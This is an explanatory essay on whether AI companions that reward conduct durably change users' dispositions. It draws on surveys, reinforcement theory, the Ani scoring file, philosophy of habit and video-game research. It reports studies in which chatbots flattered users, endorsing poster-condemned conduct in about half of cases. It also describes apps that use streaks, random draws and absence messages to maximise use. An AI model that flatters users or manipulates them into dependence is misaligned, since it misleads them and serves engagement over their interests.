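# Do AI companions that reward user behaviour durably change users' dispositions?

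## The question and the terms it needs

An AI companion is a chatbot or avatar that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Suppose a man talks to one every evening. When he patiently rephrases a question, its next reply is warmer, and on some apps an affection score also goes up. When he snaps, the reply is flatter. After two months, he is noticeably more patient in the chat. Does he also become more patient with his sister, who rings on Sundays and tells long stories? If he deletes the app, is he still more patient with her three months later?

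The same question applies to undesirable behaviour. If warm replies can teach patience, warm replies to jealousy or bossiness can presumably teach those too. Answering the question in either case requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

### What an AI companion is, and how many people use one

Companies market some products as companions. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) gives Replika and Character.AI as examples. It separates them from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people also talk to about their emotional lives, though their makers did not design them for that. Lawmakers disagree on what counts as a companion. The CHAT Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover software that "exists for the primary purpose of simulating emotional interaction", friendship, companionship or therapeutic talk.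 California's law, according to a California Assembly document, covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations, with some exemptions. The federal bill would probably exclude ChatGPT, while California's definition could include it unless an exemption applies.

The definition used here is based on how people use the software. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) likewise calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". There is some evidence that users themselves blur the distinction between companion products and general chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed people over several weeks and found that, by the third week, their perceptions of a generic chatbot had moved close to their perceptions of their own companions. The marketing also hardly matters for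 a question about reward, because the man gets a warm reply for his patience whether or not the company advertised the software as a friend.

In the best survey of 2026, fairly few US adults used chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half (49%) used chatbots, one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship.

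*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, counting 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The term covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, report that 66% of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had used it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys therefore nearly agree on how many people turn to a chatbot for company, and most of the gap between 27% and 4% comes from whether using one for amusement counts.

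Figures for young people are higher and vary just as widely. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that Robb presented, 72% had used an AI companion, but only 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

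Self-reports could also be too low. Shimabukuro (2026), reviewing the Elon survey, cites a Stanford study of Character.AI users in which fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but more than 80% of the conversations they donated sought emotional or social support. Character.AI users are an unusual group (3% of adults in the Pew survey), so that gap may not hold for everyone. A range of 4% to 10% of US adults seems a reasonable working figure, depending on whether emotional support counts.

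### Dispositions and their look-alikes

A disposition is a stable tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way across many situations. If the man has become more patient, he is more patient with his sister, a slow cashier and a new colleague, on bad days as well as good ones. Four other changes can look like a change in disposition to an observer.

He might just be in a good mood. He closes the app feeling pleased, and when his sister rings ten minutes later, he listens to her whole story. The effect is gone by the next morning.

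He might have changed an attitude, meaning his evaluation of something. For example, he might now think impatience is an ugly trait and say so on a questionnaire, but still interrupt his sister as before.

He might have picked up a skill, such as a tactful way to bring a rambling speaker back to the point. A skill is something he can use when he wants to, but having it doesn't determine how often he will want to. Some users are looking for this kind of practice. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions.

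Or he might have formed a habit tied to one setting. He would then be patient automatically when he opens the chat window but not when he answers the phone, much as some people swear on weekends but never at work.

These distinctions matter because a single measurement often cannot separate them. *How Human is AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor performance and others encouraged it to feel proud. The participants then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product rollout. Those who had blamed the chatbot expressed more negative emotion in the email than those who had praised it. That could be the start of a harsher disposition, but leftover irritation explains it just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to observe the same people later, dealing with someone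 else.

### Durable change and carry-over

Carry-over means that behaviour learned with a machine or game spreads to how a person treats other people. The man's patience carries over if he also becomes more patient with his sister.

A change is durable if researchers can still measure it after the reward has stopped, with three months as the working minimum. This period is a convention, long enough to outlast a mood or the novelty of a new app and short enough to be practical for a study. Stopping the reward matters more than the exact number of months. If the man is still using the app after a year and is still patient with his sister, the warm replies may be sustaining his patience. Researchers can't tell whether he has changed or is merely responding to continued encouragement until the replies stop.

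Few studies come near this standard. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of what is known about chatbot companionship comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Longer studies exist, but they are not necessarily relevant. Shimabukuro describes one by Folk and Dunn that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months to test whether chatbot use and loneliness each increase the other. Users who become lonelier may or may not treat other people differently.

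### The four steps

For a companion to change its user's dispositions by rewarding conduct, four things have to happen:

1. The system rewards some conduct.
2. The user does more of it in the app.
3. The conduct carries over to people.
4. It lasts after the reward ends.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. A developer can attach praise or points to patience and find that users ignore them. In that case they were not rewards, since a reward is a response that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to be repeated. Only the user's later behaviour shows whether that happened, so a description of an app's features establishes little more than what its makers were trying to reward.

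The man may be more patient in the app because he has learned that this chatbot gives polite users better conversation. People often learn rules that apply to particular places. His sister talks to him the same way whether or not he is polite, so this rule gives him no reason to be more polite to her.

An effect can also carry over to other situations without lasting, and most experiments cannot rule this out. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 1,261 participants in total. People who had worked on a creative task with an AI later rated another person's work more harshly than people who believed they had worked with a human. The effect of working with the AI therefore carried over to the treatment of people. But the studies compared kinds of partner and did not reward harshness, so they do not show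 whether reward can have the same effect. Nor does a rating given soon after a task show how anyone will judge three months later.

Each of the four steps can be plausible even if all four are unlikely to hold together, because their uncertainties compound. For illustration, if each step has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

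### How large is an effect?

Studies in this literature often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose a patience scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with a companion that rewards patience average 54 while a comparison group averages 50. Then d is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4.

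In the email experiment, participants who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 on the researchers' measure of negative emotion, and those who had praised it averaged 1.38. The standard deviations were 1.47 and 0.81, which combine to about 1.19 if the groups were equal in size. Dividing the difference of 0.83 by 1.19 gives a d of roughly 0.7. That would be a big effect if it held up, but the experiment had only about 150 participants across four conditions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2.

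The correlation r measures how strongly two things go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear association) to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For two groups of equal size the two numbers convert into each other:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.2, this gives a d of 0.4 / √0.96, or about 0.41, and r² is 0.04. A headline could therefore report the same result as "a d of 0.41" or as "4% of the variance", which would give readers quite different impressions. Perhaps the most intuitive measure is how often a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.41, this happens about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

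Effects also tend to shrink along a chain, so a strong effect inside an app can coexist with a weak one outside it. Suppose reward correlates at 0.5 with patience in the app, and patience in the app correlates at 0.3 with patience towards people. If reward affects the man's patience with the sister only through what he does in the app, the simplest linear model multiplies the two figures. The correlation between reward and patience with her is then 0.15, or about 2% of the variance.

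A correlation also does not show the direction of cause. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to use AI this way, the AI use affected their social lives, or something else caused both.

### Why violent video games are the closest precedent

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether violent video games make players more aggressive, and the argument has the same four steps. A game rewards violent acts with points, weapons and new levels, and players get better at those acts and do more of them. Researchers disagree about whether this affects how players treat the people around them and whether any effect lasts. Television and slot machines are weaker precedents. Television viewers watch violence without being rewarded for committing it,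 and slot machines reward pulling a lever, which has no counterpart in how people treat each other. The games dispute has also produced many experiments and long-term studies. Researchers have disagreed over how to measure aggression and whether to believe a small average effect, and anyone studying companions will face the same problems.

A companion differs from a shooting game in two important ways. First, it answers the user personally. The game awards the same points to anyone who makes the shot, whereas a chatbot replies to what this man has just written. He can also shape how it replies, and 28% of the companion users that Rainie and Husser surveyed had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them. Second, it can talk about his life outside the app. In the same survey, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people.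 A companion could therefore affect how he treats his sister by advising him, which a shooting game can't do. This also makes research harder, because a man who follows good advice about his sister may look just like a man whose character has changed.

The other disanalogy is that the user addresses a companion as someone. Typing a patient message to a companion is almost exactly like texting a sister, whereas shooting a figure on a screen is quite unlike anything a player does to people. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) argue in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that this similarity matters. A person who sees an AI as conscious, they say, draws on the same mental schemas he uses with people, so his treatment of the AI appears to carry over to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a longitudinal study that fits this view, in which people who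 saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with others. The paper takes this result to suggest that carry-over requires seeing the chatbot as humanlike. The result doesn't establish this, because the effects were self-reported, and people who are inclined to see a chatbot as a person may also be inclined to credit it with changing their lives.

Not everyone addresses a companion as if it were a person. Rainie and Husser found that 45% of the users they surveyed called AI just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, while 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, carry-over should be concentrated in a group like that 17%, and a study that averages over all users could miss it.

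## What AI companions reward

Whether an AI companion's warm replies make a user more patient depends on what the user has to do to get them. Warm replies reward patience specifically only if the user gets them for being patient, and not for typing anything at all. Apps differ on this, and a single app can use one rule for when it gives warm replies and another for when it gives points.

### Reinforcement and its schedules

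Reinforcement is the effect a reward has on the behaviour before it. In the experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner made standard in the 1930s, a hungry rat presses a lever, food drops into a tray, and the rat presses more often. If the experimenter disconnects the food, the rat gradually stops pressing, a decline psychologists call extinction. The decline is often uneven. The rat may press harder for a few minutes before giving up, and may try again the next day.

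Extinction happens when an animal keeps responding but no longer gets a reward. Spending a month in a different cage weakens the response much less. By the same logic, deleting the app does not extinguish the man's patience with his sister. Sundays when he hears her out and nothing good comes of it would do so, if anything would. If she is warmer to him in return, her warmth replaces the app's reward.

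A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. There are four basic ones:

- **Fixed ratio.** Every fifth message earns a coin, say. Animals and people tend to respond quickly and then pause after each reward.
- **Variable ratio.** One response in five earns a reward on average, but nobody can predict which. Slot machines work this way, and responding is fast and steady.
- **Fixed interval.** The first response after a set time earns the reward, and earlier ones earn nothing. Responding picks up as the time approaches. A daily log-in bonus is close to this.
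- **Variable interval.** The waiting time changes unpredictably, which produces slow, regular checking, as with a phone that might have a new message.

Behaviour usually persists longer after rewards stop if only some responses were rewarded. One explanation is that the animal or person can't easily tell that the rewards have ended. Suppose a companion praises one patient message in five, at random. The chance of ten messages in a row going without praise is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so such a run would give the man little reason to think the praise had ended. If the companion had praised every patient message, he would notice the first omission. Occasional praise could therefore leave him patient for quite a while after it stops, without any change in his disposition. A follow-up at three months reduces the risk of mistaking this persistence for a changed disposition, but may not remove it, particularly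 if he has had few occasions to be patient in the meantime.

### Contingent reward, unconditional approval and the missing penalty

How strongly a reward depends on some conduct can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(reward | conduct) − P(reward | no conduct)

Here is how it would come out for the man's patience under three arrangements, with invented figures:

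| Arrangement | Warm reply to a patient message | Warm reply to a rude message | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent reward | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Unconditional approval | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| No penalty for rudeness | 40% | 40% | 0 |

If an AI companion rewards a user only when it detects patience, the user should show more of whatever the software counts as patience while in the app. That might only be longer messages and the word "please".

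A companion that approves of a user however he behaves gives him no reason to prefer patience to rudeness. Since its warmth is available only in the app, it should reinforce opening the app. The companion could still change how he treats his sister, but through persuasion rather than reinforcement. If he describes hanging up on her and the companion replies that he was right to protect his evening, he may believe it. One such reply could be enough, even if he has not become any ruder in the chat.

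A chatbot that neither penalises nor rewards rudeness answers a user's questions equally well, and no more warmly, when he is rude. Rudeness often benefits him slightly, because it saves effort or relieves annoyance. His sister, for example, might go quiet or hang up if he were rude to her, but the chatbot does neither. He is therefore likely to become ruder in the app if he was holding back before, and otherwise to change very little. A chatbot that rewarded rudeness could make even a user with no urge to be rude behave more rudely.

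Real products mix these arrangements. A chatbot can approve of everything a user reports about his life and still respond coldly to his insults.

### How readily chatbots approve

General-purpose chatbots come closer to unconditional approval than human advisers do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

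The researchers tested the models on three sets of material. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only posts where readers had decided against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster is 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

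In one example from the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, a person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human reader replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The percentages count only replies that explicitly took a side, leaving out neutral and implicit ones. For the advice requests, the median model gave 885 such replies, or 29% of the total. Users would therefore get explicit approval less often than the percentages suggest, although Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval too. In the preprint's count of all replies, nearly every model still endorsed users more than humans did.

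The phrase "49% more often" is also ambiguous. Humans endorsed the user in 39% of the advice requests, and the models' rate was 48% higher. That puts the models at about 87% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is relative. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline.

Which reading is right affects how close the models come to unconditional approval. When the condemned Reddit posts were scored in the same open-ended way as the advice requests, the models endorsed 56% of them. Approval would then be about 31 points lower for condemned conduct than for ordinary requests on the first reading, but only 2 points lower on the second. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of question. On the first reading, which is likelier, the models were much too lenient but still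 distinguished between better and worse conduct.

None of the 11 models was a companion app, and all dated from 2025 or earlier. A companion that plays a jealous partner could well respond with approval less often.

### Ani's scoring rules

Ani, an animated character in the Grok chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a much more overt case of contingent reward. *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, describes Ani as a flirtatious companion for adults. The testers found that Grok's companions have relationship levels, which rise when users spend time talking to them and do things the companions "like". Keeping up a streak of unbroken use unlocks clothing for the character. When xAI launched the companions in 2025, Social Media Today reported that users had to reach a certain relationship level to open the explicit mode.

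What Ani "likes" is harder to establish, because the best evidence is a leak. cyoungberg's *Grok Companion Extracted Params* contains a configuration file with point values, apparently extracted from the app. The file is undated, cyoungberg doesn't say how they obtained it, and xAI may have changed the rules since.

Some evidence supports the configuration file's authenticity. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind several characters, including Ani. A separately posted copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has nearly the same text. It also includes an instruction to answer in a "happy, curious voice", which the configuration file assigns to one range of scores. The copy's Chinese translation has the instruction for the next range up. This suggests the score ranges were in use, though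 it doesn't confirm the points.

According to the file, a language model reads the conversation and decides how much to add to or subtract from a "relationship meter". The meter's ranges run from "zero" (0 to 5) through "neutral", "interested" and "attracted" to "intimate" (76 to 100), and Ani's tone of voice changes with them. The model grades by three sets of rules, for an early, a middle and a last stage:

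| Conduct | Early (neutral) | Middle (interested) | Last (intimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being creative, kind and curious | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opening up about one's own life | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Light romantic remarks | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Sexual compliments | no separate rule | no separate rule | +5 to +10 |
| Remarks inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no separate rule |
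| Rudeness | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

For example, a user in the early stage might have a score of 20. He says hello (+1), then asks a thoughtful question about Ani's dog (+3 to +6). He mentions that he has had a hard week at work (+1 to +3) and adds that talking to Ani is the best part of his day (+5 to +10). Then Ani repeats something and he tells it to shut up (−3 to −8). He gains 2 to 17 points in total, which brings his score to between 22 and 37. At the upper end, five messages, including the abusive one, have taken him to the "interested" stage.

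In the last stage, the same five messages would earn him between −4 and +5. If he replaced the romantic remark with a sexual compliment, he would get between −1 and +11.

The rewarded conduct therefore changes as the score rises. A sexual compliment early on would presumably count as inappropriate and lose the user 5 to 10 points, but in the last stage it earns 5 to 10. Kindness earns points throughout, but never the most. Romantic remarks earn more in the first two stages, and by the last stage sexual compliments earn about twice as much.

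It is unclear what disposition, if any, this would teach. A user might become more courteous, learn to treat courtesy as a step towards sex, or learn only how to raise Ani's score. A study that averaged over users at different stages would mix people whom the app rewards for different things.

A user may also soon have no more points to earn. If every message earns the midpoint of its range and the middle rules apply from 35 to 75, a user who starts at 6 and is always kind reaches the last stage in 14 messages, and one who makes only romantic remarks reaches it in 9. If the meter stops at 100, a user with a full score can't gain points by being kind but can still lose them by being rude. Levels might motivate users for longer, since they seem to be counted separately. The file locks one change of outfit until level 3, and Tech Dev Notes' fan page *Ani* lists an outfit that unlocks at level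 5.

Ani's replies also reward users, though not necessarily for the same behaviour as the meter. The character instructions in the file describe an "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" girlfriend who expects undivided adoration. One instruction is to be cold towards rude users, and another is to shout expletives at them. Some users would find the shouting unpleasant, but others might find it funny and provoke it on purpose, in which case it rewards the rudeness that the meter penalises.

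### Levels, coins and streaks in other apps

Ani's rules name kindness and rudeness, but the visible rewards in other popular companions mostly concern something else. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five apps with large user bases: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded and annotated scripted walk-throughs of each app, before and after paying for a subscription. Their results describe the apps as of November 2025.

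Replika, Linky and Paradot have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". All three also give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky and Paradot give it for switching on notifications, and Paradot and HiWaifu give it for inviting friends. Linky also has leaderboards, slot-machine games and random draws for cards of varying rarity, which put spending on something like a variable-ratio schedule. Nomi has no levels, games or shop. Even apps without log-in bonuses encourage regular visits, for example by sending messages of concern after an absence.

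Almost all of these rewards depend on opening the app, staying in it, spending money or bringing in other users. A user who insults their Replika every evening can still collect the daily currency. Replika's avatar also displays pleasure when the user buys it something. Although this is contingent reward in the strict sense, the behaviour it rewards is a purchase.

The levels may be the exception, since they could depend on points for kindness, as they apparently do with Ani. Rauh and colleagues found that certain actions raise the level, but their walk-throughs were too short to uncover every rule. Paradot once moved them up a level without explanation. A hidden rule can still reinforce behaviour, as it did with the rat, but only if the reward follows that behaviour closely enough to distinguish it from everything else the user did. An unexpected rise in level after a long, varied conversation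 is unlikely to do that.

The available evidence suggests that most companions reward time spent more clearly than they reward virtue or vice. Approval probably encourages use too, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that affirmed them. The most direct effect of such rewards is likely to be more use of the app. Any effect on how users treat other people would have to be indirect, for instance because users have less time for them or hear more often that they were right.

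## The view that rewarded conduct becomes character

On one view, the man's evenings with the app are practice. The chatbot's warm replies encourage him to behave patiently, and after doing so hundreds of times he becomes a more patient person, with his sister as well as with the chatbot. Philosophers defended versions of this idea long before chatbots existed, and psychologists who study aggression have since proposed a mechanism for it.

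### Aristotle and Kant on habit

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, compares virtues to crafts. People learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it, and likewise "we become just by doing just acts". Playing the lyre also produces bad players as well as good ones, and someone who keeps giving way to anger becomes irascible by the same process that makes another person good-tempered.

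Aristotle thinks that to act justly in the full sense, a person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. Someone can do a just act without meeting these conditions, just as he can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or at someone else's suggestion, without being a grammarian. This supports the objection that a man who is patient for the sake of warm replies isn't really patient. But Aristotle also thinks that people come to choose just acts for their own sake, and develop a firm character, by doing such acts often. The early acts can therefore have other motives. He even approves of outside pressure, saying that lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them. On this account, the app could get the man started, provided that he later comes to value patience itself.

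Aristotle also suggests judging whether this has happened by what the person enjoys. The man has become patient if he listens to his sister's long story gladly, or at least without minding, but not yet if he has to force himself. A researcher who only counted his interruptions would miss this difference.

Aristotle had in mind practice on other people, though, and a chatbot isn't a person. Immanuel Kant's argument about animals helps extend the idea to chatbots. Kant thought nobody could wrong an animal, because animals lack reason and so have no moral status. He still objected to a man shooting his dog once it was too old to work. *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes his warning that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". This argument doesn't require the dog to matter morally, so it could also apply to software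 that feels nothing.

### From dogs to robots

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, made that extension. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she explored whether the law should give robotic companions limited protection, modelled on animal abuse laws, because people project emotions onto them. Sweeney describes a workshop in which Darling gave participants small robotic dinosaurs and told them to hit the toys. The participants were clearly uncomfortable, although they knew the toys felt no pain. Darling is mainly concerned about the effect on people, and MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* quotes her asking "what happens to us if we kick the robots".

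As evidence, Darling cites abuse-reporting laws in many US states, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. Sweeney replies that this is only a correlation. A violent man may hurt both his dog and his child because he is violent, in which case hurting the dog did not make him more dangerous to the child. She adds that people believe an animal cries out because it is in pain, but do not believe this of a robot.

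I think Sweeney's second point weakens Kant's version of the argument more than Aristotle's.

In Kant's account, a man hardens himself by learning to ignore suffering, which does not describe someone who swears at a program he knows cannot suffer. Aristotle's account could still apply to that person, because it holds that people acquire character the way they learn to play the lyre, through repetition alone.

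Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) that abusing a robot can reveal a vice the person already has. This differs from Darling's claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Sparrow calls the Kantian view the "cruel habits" argument and declines to rely on it, because scholars disagree sharply about whether fantasy affects behaviour. In one of his examples, a man speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist, and on his account it can be a vice even if the man never treats a person that way.

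If Sparrow is right, users who are cruel to a chatbot would tend to be crueller to people as well, even if the chatbot had not changed them. A correlation between the two would therefore be weak evidence for the habit view.

### How an episode could become a trait

The General Aggression Model is the most detailed account of how repetition might change a person. Anderson and Bushman (2002) built it in *Human Aggression* by combining several narrower theories, including theories of how people learn by observation and how unpleasant events cause anger.

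The model's basic unit is an episode, meaning one cycle of a social interaction. A person's traits, beliefs and moods combine with the situation to affect his thoughts, feelings and level of arousal. He then makes a quick, automatic judgement of what is going on. If he has the time and mental capacity, and the first judgement is both important and unsatisfying, he thinks again. Then he acts, and the other person's response becomes part of the next episode. Anderson and Bushman give the example of someone who gets bumped. He will probably take the bump as an attack if he has been having aggressive thoughts, or as an accident if he has been thinking about how crowded the room is.

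Anderson and Bushman attribute long-term change to what they call knowledge structures. These include beliefs about particular people or groups, patterns for recognising events such as insults, and scripts, which are well-rehearsed sequences of behaviour for particular situations. Rehearsing a script strengthens its existing links to other concepts in memory and adds new ones, so that more things can bring it to mind. With enough rehearsal the script becomes "chronically accessible", meaning it comes to mind easily in many situations. They regard personality as, in effect, the sum of a person's knowledge structures, so on their account a lasting change in these structures is a change in personality.

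When the chatbot misunderstands the man, he assumes an honest mistake and rephrases, and it replies warmly. If this happens ten times an evening for 60 evenings, he practises that response 600 times. His sister rings only eight or nine times in that time. When she misunderstands him, the response he practised with the chatbot may be the first to come to mind.

The model could apply to rudeness in a chat even if the rudeness isn't aggression. Anderson and Bushman define aggression as behaviour intended to harm another individual, by someone who believes that it will do harm and that the target wants to avoid it. Swearing at something you take to be a mere program doesn't qualify. But they think that people can acquire aggressive scripts without being aggressive, for instance by watching thousands of television scenes in which someone settles a dispute with a gun. A user could likewise rehearse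 a script in the chat that would be aggressive if he followed it with a person.

Under the model, a change could also outlast the app by altering how other people respond to the user. Anderson and Bushman write that as a child becomes more aggressive, relationships with parents, teachers and non-aggressive classmates tend to get worse, and the child may spend more time with other troublesome children. A good change could last in the same way, with the sister's warmth replacing the app's as the reward.

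In 2006 Katherine Buckley and Craig Anderson extended this account to learning in general and called it the General Learning Model. It covers any conduct, including helping, rather than aggression alone. *Aggressive motivation mediates the influence of prosocial video game play on young children's aggressive behavior* (2025) summarises the mechanisms. According to the model, short-term effects come from priming (bringing related thoughts to mind), arousal and imitation, and long-term effects come from learning by observation and from changes in emotional responses, including desensitisation. An experiment that measures people a few minutes after a game or chat can therefore test only the short-term part of the model.

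### The argument in premises

Applied to AI companions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A companion's replies lead its user to behave in a certain way more often in the app. *(Empirical)*
2. Behaving that way towards the companion activates thoughts, feelings and scripts that the user also relies on with people. *(Empirical)*
3. Repetition makes these so accessible that they affect how he treats people in many situations. *(Empirical)*
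4. They remain accessible, and keep affecting how he treats people, after the companion stops rewarding him. *(Empirical)*
5. A tendency this broad and stable is a disposition. *(True by definition)*
6. Therefore, the companion has given its user a lasting disposition.

Whether the new disposition is a virtue or a vice is a separate, moral question.

Premise 2 is more plausible for companions than for games, because typing to a chatbot is so much like texting a person. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the difference is greatest for users who see the chatbot as conscious. Premise 3 is less secure. Sweeney cites a study in which conversational habits that children had practised with artificial agents did not appear to carry over to their conversations with people.

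The model gives a reason to believe premise 4, but the same reason counts against premise 3 for adults. Anderson and Bushman hold that well-rehearsed knowledge structures are hard to change, and they use this to explain why attempts to reform aggressive people succeed less often as those people get older. A script that the man has rehearsed 600 times might therefore persist. But he has been talking to his sister for decades, so his old way of talking to her is much better rehearsed. If the view is correct, companions should change children more than adults. Aristotle would presumably agree, since he thought the habits people form in their youth make "all the difference".

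### Training kindness

If a companion can train cruelty, the same mechanism should let it train kindness, and some people hope to use companions this way. Linthicum and colleagues report that a central theme of their workshop was that companions should give people practice at human connection, not replace it. For example, a shy user could rehearse an apology or a difficult request with no consequences if it came out clumsily.

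There is a little evidence that this can help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed for wellness came to feel more connected to their university than those who received no intervention. The paper describes the evidence for such benefits as tentative. Feeling more connected to a university also doesn't show that students treat people better.

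Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is a virtue. He argues that kindness requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding who can benefit from it, and patting a robot dog benefits nobody. Cruelty requires no such understanding, so people can be truly cruel to robots but not truly kind to them. But this asymmetry concerns what deserves praise, and Sparrow explicitly leaves open that someone could become kind by practising on a robot.

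Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, develops the idea that a person could practise kindness on a robot now in order to be kind to people later. The practice wouldn't have to be real kindness, only similar enough to it. Coeckelbergh thinks this argument works best for people who know they are training, though he doubts that anyone can draw a strict line between simulating a virtue and exercising it.

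Prosocial video games, in which players help or rescue other characters, offer a more direct test. PsyPost's *Prosocial video games increase likelihood of helping others* describes experiments by Greitemeyer and Osswald in which some participants played Lemmings, guiding small creatures to safety, and others played the block-stacking game Tetris. All of them believed the researchers were studying how enjoyable classic games were. Afterwards, the Lemmings players wrote down more prosocial thoughts. *Prosocial-Media Use, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior* reports that playing prosocial games also made people more likely to help pick up fallen pencils. Differences in mood did not explain the helping, so Greitemeyer and Osswald concluded that the games probably worked by making helpful thoughts more accessible. This fits the short-term half of the General Learning Model well.

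In *Video games do affect social outcomes*, Greitemeyer and Mügge (2014) pooled 98 independent studies with 36,965 participants. Violent games were associated with more aggression and less prosocial behaviour, in line with Anderson and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis, while prosocial games were associated with less aggression and more prosocial behaviour. The pattern appeared in experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed players over time. They concluded that games cause both short-term and long-term effects.

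This symmetry supports the habit view. If the results for violent games came only from something all games do, such as exciting people or keeping them from their friends, prosocial games should not have had the opposite effects. But the effects may be small. Greitemeyer and Mügge found a correlation of −0.11 between violent games and prosocial behaviour, or about 1% of the variance. Prosocial games also both show helpful acts and reward players for them, so comparing these games with others cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

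At least one longer study found no benefit from a related kind of play, cooperative video gaming. In *Video Gaming and Children's Psychosocial Wellbeing*, Lobel, Engels and colleagues (2017) surveyed 194 children and their parents twice, a year apart. Children who played cooperatively did not become more or less prosocial. This is weak evidence against the view, partly because children can cooperate in a game about shooting people, and partly because the sample was small. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of this size would have only about a 28% chance of detecting it.

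### A coaching app that shifted traits

The best evidence that an app can change personality at all comes from a trial of PEACH, a smartphone coach. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,523 people for the trial, which they report in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*. Each participant chose to increase or decrease one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. For three months, participants exchanged messages with a chatbot twice a day. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, the chatbot gave them information, tasks, feedback and encouragement.

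The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a waiting list for the first month, and those who began coaching immediately reported more change than those who waited. Participants who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves higher on it after the coaching (d = 0.52), and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves lower (d = −0.58). Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (d = 0.35). They rated participants slightly lower on the traits participants wanted to decrease, but this difference was not statistically significant (d = −0.22). The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

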